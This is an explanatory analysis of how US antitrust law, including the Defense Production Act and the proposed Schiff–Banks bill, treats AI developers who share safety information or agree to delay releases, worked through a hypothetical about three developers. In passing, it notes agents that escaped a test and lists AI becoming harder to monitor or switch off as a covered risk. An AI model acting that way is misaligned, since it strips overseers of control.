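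Suppose that A, B and C jointly develop a misuse monitor and a court finds that their agreement illegally harmed customers by $10 million. The developers would owe $30 million if they had not filed a notification and $10 million if they had. If their lawyer put the chance of losing at 10%, filing would reduce the expected damages from $3 million to $1 million. If they lost, the developers would still have to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees. If they won and the claim had been frivolous or brought in bad faith, the plaintiffs would have to pay the developers' fees, which is an exception to the usual rule.

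The members must file within 90 days of signing a written agreement, identifying themselves and describing the venture's nature and objectives. They must also report any change in membership within 90 days. The agencies publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, but the members do not have to publish their research. They do not need approval to receive the protection.

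Just Security argues that this route will generally be unavailable to AI developers because formal contracts often do not suit fast-moving research. That objection is fair for a telephone call between two engineers, but less persuasive for a standing programme of joint tests, which needs written rules on confidentiality anyway. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has filed notifications under the law.

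The protection ends where the venture starts to control its members' other business. The law does not protect exchanging information about costs, sales, prices or marketing unless the research reasonably requires it. It also generally does not protect agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture, unless the restriction protects confidential information or the venture's own results. A joint study of misuse monitors can qualify, but the yearly cap on training compute cannot, because it would limit each developer's separate work. Holland & Knight therefore describes the law as only partial protection for pacing agreements.

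In 2004 Congress extended both protections to organisations that develop standards. To qualify, an organisation must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow fair procedures, allow appeals and seek consensus. The evaluator in the running case could meet these conditions if it wrote common safety tests in public, but not if A, B and C settled the tests privately and had the evaluator publish them.

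The limit on damages protects the standards organisation but not the companies that take part in its work. Suppose a court found that the evaluator and A had rigged a safety standard and cost a small developer $10 million in sales. If the evaluator had given notification, it would owe at most $10 million, while a judgment against A could still reach $30 million. A developer whose employees help write a standard therefore needs its own precautions against steering the standard towards its products.

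### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

None of these routes would protect a joint delay. The only existing procedure that might protect one is Section 708 of the *Defense Production Act* of 1950, which lets competitors cooperate under government supervision for national defence. The act defines national defence broadly enough to include responding to emergencies such as a pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020).

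The developers cannot start the process themselves. The U.S. Code sets out these main steps:

1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, and normally appoints an official to lead the work.
2. The official consults the Attorney General and the FTC and gets the Attorney General's approval before consulting the companies.
3. The official, the companies and the antitrust agencies draft the agreement at meetings announced at least seven days ahead. The public can attend unless the subject justifies a closed meeting.
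4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General finds that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose.

The agreement then lasts for five years unless the government renews it or ends it early. A federal employee must attend the meetings at which companies carry it out. The companies must keep records and let the government inspect them. The public can read transcripts of the drafting meetings, except for legally protected secrets. The participants must be reasonably representative of their industry, so A, B and C could not expect to get an agreement that left out every smaller developer.

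In return, companies get a defence against civil and criminal cases under federal and state antitrust law. The FTC calls this a "limited antitrust exemption", but a company must prove in court that it followed the rules, that the approved agreement covered its conduct and that the government actively supervised the agreement. It loses the defence if the plaintiff shows that it acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. Congress chose this design in 1975, when it abolished the President's power to give companies blanket immunity.

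The defence probably does not cover claims under state consumer protection law, the Congressional Research Service warns. Subscribers could therefore sue for unfair business practices over a delay that the government had approved. The defence's exact scope is unknown because no published court decision clarifies it, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*.

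Officials have needed months to use this procedure. President Trump delegated the power for medical supplies on 27 March 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency published a draft agreement on 19 May, and the final version took effect in August. In June 2026 Trump invoked the same section for munitions makers, a step that took nine months to prepare, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quotes a defence official involved in the work as saying that "sometimes we need the collective wisdom of all the assembled companies".

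The Trump administration has also used Section 708 to expand the supply of nuclear energy. Unlike these projects, an agreement to delay the release of AI models would reduce supply. Section 708 does not expressly rule out such an agreement, but the President would have to decide that slower releases served national defence. The Attorney General would also have to reject less restrictive options, such as warning hospitals and letting each developer decide alone when to release its models.

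The procedure is far too slow for a 30-day hold that starts the day after a dangerous test. The developers would need an agreement in place beforehand, with approved plans for particular emergencies. To save time, the appointed official can skip the prior consultation with the antitrust agencies if an event has already damaged or destroyed critical infrastructure and the President personally decides that an agreement is needed. Heron-3's attack on simulated hospitals would not qualify, but an attack on real hospitals might.

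The Defense Production Act's voluntary agreement power is more stable than the cybersecurity exemption. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, but U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* exempts the section on voluntary agreements. Counsel Stack's *Termination of chapter* has the same exception in a version that extends the other parts from September 2025 to September 2026.

### Matching the information to the route

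A, B and C can use different routes for different parts of the exchange. They can start by sharing the cyber threat reports that the 2015 act covers, and meanwhile ask the DOJ to review the rest. Once they have an answer, they can sign a written agreement for their joint research and notify the agencies within 90 days. None of this would protect them from the European Commission or the CMA.

The table assumes that the developers have already removed unnecessary prices, customers' names and launch dates from what they share.

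| What the developers want to share or agree on | Best US route | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical details of cyberattacks and stolen models | The 2015 exemption while it is in force, and the 2014 statement if it lapses | Sharing something outside the exemption |
| Jailbreaks that do not threaten computer systems | Business review letter | Private and state lawsuits |
| Signs of distillation | Business review letter, plus the 2015 exemption where the copier attacked a computer system | A joint decision to close an account |
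| Incident reports | The 2015 exemption for security incidents, and a business review letter for others | Details that reveal an unannounced product |
| Test methods | Notification as joint research, or as the work of a standards body | A test that unfairly shuts out a competitor |
| Test results on released models | Publication, without a special procedure | A joint decision on how to respond |
| Test results on unreleased models | Business review letter first, then notification if the results belong to joint research | Clues to a launch date |
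| Safety techniques that also improve the product | Notification as joint research | Damages for actual losses if the project harms competition |
| Training compute, schedules and release dates | None that suits an ordinary exchange, so keep them out | Evidence of coordinated releases |
| A joint delay or pacing agreement | A Defense Production Act agreement, if the President starts one | State consumer claims and failure to prove the defence |

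## Designing an antitrust safe harbour for AI safety

Existing law protects A, B and C fairly well when they share details of cyberattacks, less well when they share tests of an unreleased model, and hardly at all when they agree on a delay. On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which addresses all three situations. The bill would create two antitrust exemptions, one for sharing information and assistance about serious AI risks and one for agreements to delay or limit AI because of those risks.

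Anyone drafting protection of this kind has to make eight main choices.

| Choice | Narrower protection | Broader protection | The Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Agency guidance | A statute | A statute |
| Risks | A short list of grave dangers | Any safety problem | Six listed risks |
| Acts | Sharing information | Sharing resources and limiting products too | Both |
| Participants | Members of an approved body | Anyone | Any private organisation, and state and local governments |
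| Government's role | Approval beforehand | None | None for sharing; notice beforehand for a delay |
| Burden of proof | Companies prove that they qualify | Plaintiffs prove that they do not | On the companies |
| Private lawsuits | They continue, perhaps with lower damages | They fail | They fail if the companies prove their defence |
| Expiry | A fixed date | None | None |

The checks a safe harbour needs depend on the conduct it permits. A law that lets companies exchange only attack reports can do without government approval, because it gives them little opportunity to harm customers, but one that lets competitors hold back their products needs more checks.

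### Guidance or a statute

Many who want clearer rules have asked for guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the DOJ and the FTC for guidance specific to collaboration on AI safety and security. ITIF would start by restoring the 1996 safety zone. However, the zone's conditions suit price surveys, and an exchange among three developers would not meet them.

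A comment from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, bases its test on the stage of development instead of market share. It favours joint ventures that work on a technology before anyone sells it and place no unnecessary limits on later competition. Its reasoning is that a company can't capture all the benefits of a basic discovery, so companies acting alone will do too little research. Under this test, A, B and C could jointly study misuse monitors despite their 85% share. The test is less useful for Heron-3, because a result from an unreleased model can reveal when A will start selling it.

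The International Center for Law & Economics argues that legal uncertainty does harm mainly by leading companies to narrow, postpone or abandon projects, although the size of that harm is unknown.

Other proposals allow for legislation. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 analysis, which Just Security quotes, suggested that either guidance or a safe harbour might reassure cautious legal departments. Felstead's March 2026 article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could extend an existing law to cover safety work or copy the 2015 cybersecurity exemption. Schiff and Banks took the second approach.

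The main argument for a statute is that guidance can't stop a private lawsuit or a claim under state law. Just Security adds that 20 months passed between the DOJ and FTC's 2014 statement on cybersecurity and the law that followed it. The agencies could publish a similar statement on AI while Congress debates, so that companies would at least know how they viewed the less contested exchanges of information.

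### The six risks the bill covers

The bill defines a covered risk as the potential for one of these things to happen:

- A foreign adversary, or an organisation it controls, steals, distils, weaponises or develops AI in a way that seriously threatens US national security. The adversaries are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.
- AI gives substantial help to someone developing or using a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
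- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, badly enough to have a significant effect on security or on national public health or safety.
- AI becomes much harder for the people responsible for it to monitor, control or switch off.
- AI improves itself, or helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above.
- AI is open to unauthorised access that would benefit a foreign adversary or create a substantial risk of another listed harm.

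The sponsors have mostly promoted the bill as a defence against China. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) begins with espionage "by Communist China". But only the first risk always requires a foreign adversary. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July would fit the fourth risk, although no foreign government was involved.

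The list leaves out many ordinary safety problems. A could not normally use the exemption to share a method for stopping its model from inventing medical advice, because bad advice to individual patients is not a listed risk. Fraud, bias and most privacy failures are also missing. The exemption therefore does not cover features that developers commonly use to win customers.

The bill covers distillation more clearly than the 2015 act does. Its definition of unauthorised access includes systematic querying designed to copy a model's abilities, even through ordinary paid accounts. The sponsors' one-page summary, Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), reports that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account,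 which a busy customer could easily reach.

Copying by an American start-up would not fall under the bill's first risk, and would fall under the sixth only if it created a substantial risk of another listed harm. Developers may not know who is behind a group of accounts when they first compare clues. They could probably still share those clues, because the bill covers the potential for foreign theft and protects efforts to identify and investigate it. If they learned that the copier was a domestic competitor, they would need another reason to keep sharing.

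### What companies could share

The first exemption lets two or more organisations exchange information or assistance relating to a covered risk. They must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with that risk, which can include testing for, investigating or reducing it. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one organisation could lend another chips for a security test as well as send it a report.

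The bill's "exclusive purpose" requirement allows "not more than an insubstantial part of the relevant action" to have another purpose. Suppose A and B spend 59 minutes of an hour-long call on a weapons test and one minute on the date of a conference. They would probably keep the exemption. If they spent that minute agreeing on a launch date instead, a court might find that minute substantial because of its commercial importance. The bill doesn't specify whether judges should measure time, value or motive.

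Recipients must also use what they receive for a covered purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit its use for anything else. The bill doesn't define these controls, but a recipient could show that only its security staff could open the file, that it logged their access and that its pricing staff never saw the contents. If B used A's report to plan a product launch, B would lose the exemption, but A could keep its own if it had sent the report in good faith.

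Under the bill, this exemption does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 act's list also includes exchanges of customer lists and plans for future competition, but the bill omits both. A developer could therefore argue that a release date belonged in a security report, though it would still have to prove that it included the date for a security purpose. Congress could remove this argument by adding the two missing items to the bill.

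### What companies could agree to delay

The second exemption goes much further than the 2015 act. It lets companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI if their only purpose is to reduce covered risks. Before they start, they must send the head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

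Just Security gives two examples of why companies might need a safe harbour. In one, company A restricts a new hacking model to trusted partners for three months so that foreign laboratories can't distil it. This works only if company B also restricts its model of similar ability. If B releases that model to everyone immediately, the laboratories can distil it instead, and A loses sales for almost no gain in security.

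The other example is government testing. An executive order asked developers to voluntarily allow a 30-day government review before releasing new frontier models, and earlier reports mentioned 90 days. A developer that wanted to allow 90 days might fear losing customers to competitors that allowed only 30. An agreement among the developers would solve that problem, but so would a law requiring all of them to allow 90 days.

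The bill sets few limits on the delay. The companies could begin it minutes after sending the notice, without the DOJ's approval, and the bill sets no maximum length. They would not have to show that a shorter delay or a simple warning would have failed. By comparison, for a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, the Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably work.

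The sponsors' summaries make the bill sound narrower than it is. The one-page summary says companies must notify the DOJ before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for delays and limits. Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) describes delays to the deployment of high-risk models, while the bill covers the development and training of any AI.

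The list of excluded conduct also has a gap, because it applies only to the exemption for sharing. Price fixing would still be illegal, because a price agreement does not delay or limit AI. It is less clear whether a boycott would be. If several cloud providers agreed to refuse chips to a developer that failed a safety test, they could describe the refusal as a limit on training. They would have to prove their purpose, but the text doesn't rule out the argument.

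### What a company would have to prove

Both exemptions are affirmative defences. If subscribers sued, they would first have to show that the companies had violated the antitrust laws. Any company claiming an exemption would then have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill requires.

This discourages abuse, because companies usually have the best evidence of their own motives, but it also weakens the reassurance they want. A judge can often dismiss a weak complaint within months, but a dispute over motive usually requires emails and witnesses. Suppose a case costs $1 million to defend if the judge dismisses it at the start and $15 million if it goes to trial. A developer with an honest purpose could win under the bill and still spend close to $15 million.

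The defence applies only to antitrust claims, so subscribers could still sue under consumer protection law. Its effect on stricter state antitrust laws is uncertain. The bill borrows the 2015 act's definition, which covers state antitrust laws only if they are consistent with federal law, and adds that laws are consistent to the extent that they do not conflict. A state could argue that its stricter law conflicts with federal law and so falls outside the exemption, while the companies would argue that there is no conflict and the exemption applies.

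The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption would not prevent an injunction if the companies failed to prove their defence. Even if they proved it, the court could still stop the conduct if the DOJ showed that it was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. For example, delaying a model might keep it from hospital engineers who would have used it to repair their networks, while attackers went on using older models.

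However, the DOJ could not defeat a proven defence by showing that customers lost far more than they gained. If a six-month delay cost customers $1 billion and made an attack only slightly less likely, the delay would remain protected. Under the bill, courts would consider the companies' purpose and the overall effect on risk instead of weighing harms against benefits, as the rule of reason requires.

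Customers might not know that an agreement existed. The DOJ would have to keep the notices from the public and could use them only when it sought an injunction. Secrecy makes sense while attackers could exploit the danger a notice describes, but the bill doesn't require publication after the danger has passed.

### The bill's path through Congress

The stand-alone bill became S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a page in the American Institute of Physics' science legislation tracker, records the Senate introduction. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House the same day. The endorsers listed in the sponsors' release include Google, the Future of Life Institute and Health-ISAC, which shares security information among health organisations.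 OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

The sponsors also tried to use the defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Latta offered a version of the exemption in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which was probably an amendment to that bill. Its second exemption covered exchanges of information and assistance to coordinate "strategies" for reducing risks through delay. The stand-alone bill directly covers the agreement to delay.

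*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), which Semafor published in September, is unclear about how far the senators got. Its headline says they "sought" the exemption, but its opening sentence says they "had secured" it earlier in the year. Both could be true if negotiators had accepted the language for a draft that the full Senate had not passed. The Congressional Record lists amendment 6561, which Schiff submitted for himself and Banks. If that was their proposal, the listing shows only that they sought the exemption, because senators can submit amendments that never receive a vote.

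Neither chamber had probably passed the exemption by late July. A Senate vote to open debate on the defence bill failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 to 206. MeriTalk's summary of the technology provisions mentions a programme for reporting AI incidents at the Defense Department but no antitrust exemption. The sponsors introduced their separate bill on 23 July, which they would have had less reason to do if the House had just approved the same language.

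By 1 December 2026 there was no clear public sign that either chamber had voted on the stand-alone bill. Lawmakers were still trying to add provisions to the final defence bill, but those with the most momentum concerned chip exports to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the exemption does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

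They would do so under different leadership, because the Democrats won both chambers in November. Two supporters of the bill, Whitesides and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, are among the chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation. They can promote the exemption there, but Lau and colleagues also describe Democrats preparing investigations of AI companies. Members investigating those companies may be reluctant to relax the antitrust laws for them.

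### Unnecessary, or dangerous to competition

Some critics of an exemption say that companies don't need one because the law already allows legitimate safety work. Others say that it would let the largest companies protect themselves from competition. Each objection applies better to a different half of the bill.

Jonathan Kanter, who led the DOJ's Antitrust Division under President Biden, objects that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work", according to Mondaq. He is probably right about most threat reports. But his opinion would not bind a judge in a private lawsuit, and his own division withdrew the guidance that companies might have used to confirm that such work is legal.

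Kanter also says that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". That is true of many safeguards, since a company can repair its own model without help from another. The claim is less convincing when copiers spread a distillation campaign across several companies' services.

Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, argues that existing laws can deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". This is a good answer to a developer that says it can't slow down unless its competitors do too, because the threat of liability gives it a reason to hold back an unsafe product on its own. But product liability usually applies after someone has been harmed, and it does not give companies a way to warn each other about attacks they have just discovered.

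The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is more worried about competition. He told an audience in Washington that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies were trying to keep newcomers out. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had by then asked Congress and regulators for much broader protection, an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

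The exemption for sharing gives companies few ways to keep out competitors. Sharing a threat report does not stop a newcomer from training a model. Just Security points out that smaller developers could use the exemption too, and that start-ups have fewer resources for legal reviews. But the bill does not require large developers to admit small ones to their exchanges. PYMNTS reports that some smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the industry's largest firms. Congress could address that concern by requiring exchanges to admit any developer that meets published security standards.

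The exemption for delay strengthens Ferguson's objection. Large companies that feared no newcomer could agree to stop improving their models and save the money they would have spent competing with one another. The delay would not bind a newcomer that had never agreed to it, and might give that newcomer time to catch up. But the large companies could also seek help from cloud providers, whose refusal to supply chips would affect developers outside the agreement.

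The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's unnamed experts, most of whom opposed an exemption, raised both objections. One thought a standards body could do the work under existing law, and another warned that safety can be a pretext.

If exchanging attack reports is already lawful, an exemption for it would do little harm to competition. It would mainly reassure companies, which is roughly what Just Security says the 2015 act does. Companies probably do need an exemption to agree on a joint delay without antitrust risk, because such agreements can harm customers. Congress therefore has a strong case for exempting the exchange of attack reports even if it rejects an exemption for joint delays.

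Even an unnecessary exemption can do harm. If Congress protects exchanges about six listed risks, a plaintiff may argue that it considered other safety exchanges illegal. The bill does not address that argument, but adding a sentence directing courts to judge other exchanges under ordinary antitrust law, with no presumption against them, would remove most of the problem.

### How Congress could narrow the exemption for delay

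Congress could keep an emergency exemption while making it harder to abuse. For instance, it could require three days' notice unless an attack was already under way. It could restrict delays to models that fail a stated test, and end each delay after 30 days unless the companies showed that the danger remained. It could also apply the list of excluded conduct to the exemption, so that cloud providers couldn't use the exemption to defend a boycott.

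Each limit has a drawback. A three-day notice period could be too long if attackers were about to discover the danger, and a stated test might miss a model that was dangerous in a new way. Congress could let the DOJ shorten the notice period or approve another test, which would do less harm than giving every agreement unlimited time.

The two exemptions could also last for different lengths of time. The 2015 act shows the disadvantage of a short term. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November 2026, 35 industry groups were again asking Congress to renew the act before its latest extension ran out. Companies need stable rules for a permanent exchange of threat reports. An exemption for delay is more experimental, so it could expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. The law should still protect agreements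 made before the expiry date until their original terms end.

### The running case under the bill

The table shows how A, B and C would probably fare if the bill became law as written.

| What they want to do | Would the bill protect it? | What they would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Share clues about foreign distillation | Probably | The clues relate to a serious threat, and only security staff use them |
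| Share a prompt that helps people make a chemical weapon | Probably | The help is substantial, and they share it to prevent misuse |
| Share the edited report on Heron-3 | Probably | The attack could become a cyber weapon or disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Share the original report on Heron-3 | Not the cost figure; doubtful for the launch date | Each remaining detail serves a security purpose |
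| Hold back models that fail the hospital test for 30 days | Probably, after notice to the DOJ | The hold is meant to protect hospitals |
| Hold back all models for 30 days | Doubtful | The same, even for a model that passes |
| Exchange prices | No | No proof of a good purpose would help |
| Cap each developer's training compute for a year | Doubtful | Reducing a specific covered risk is the cap's exclusive purpose |

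A would still need to edit its report. In the original, A discloses that the new monitor adds 4% to the cost of each query, and the bill does not protect exchanges of cost information. The figure might help B's engineers decide whether to install the monitor, but A would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law to share it. Sharing the launch date would be hard to justify because B can test its own model without knowing when A plans to release Heron-3.

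B and C would each need to show what they did with the edited report. B could produce its access log, the results of its own test and a record of the repair it made. If C had sent the report to its product planners, it could lose its protection even though A and B kept theirs. The evaluator and the cloud provider could use the exemption too, but the provider would need an information barrier between its cloud security staff and the people who sell its competing models.

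The 30-day hold on all releases would probably fail on its facts. Delaying B's model would not reduce the danger to hospitals. A would also have to prove its good faith, which could be hard because the hold would end before A's planned launch and so would not delay it. B might find this easier, because the hold would cost it $40 million.

The hold on models that fail the test matches the bill better. Before it starts, the developers would need to tell the DOJ which attack they fear, which models they will hold back and for how long. They should also write down why warning the hospitals would not be enough. The bill doesn't require this explanation, but having it would help them prove their purpose.

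The second exemption could make a large difference to the yearly cap on training compute. Under existing law, a court would probably find the cap illegal without hearing the developers' reasons. Under the bill, A could name self-improving AI as the specific risk, send a notice and argue about its purpose at trial. The $3.4 billion that the three developers would save on training would make A's case difficult, but a judge would have to consider it.
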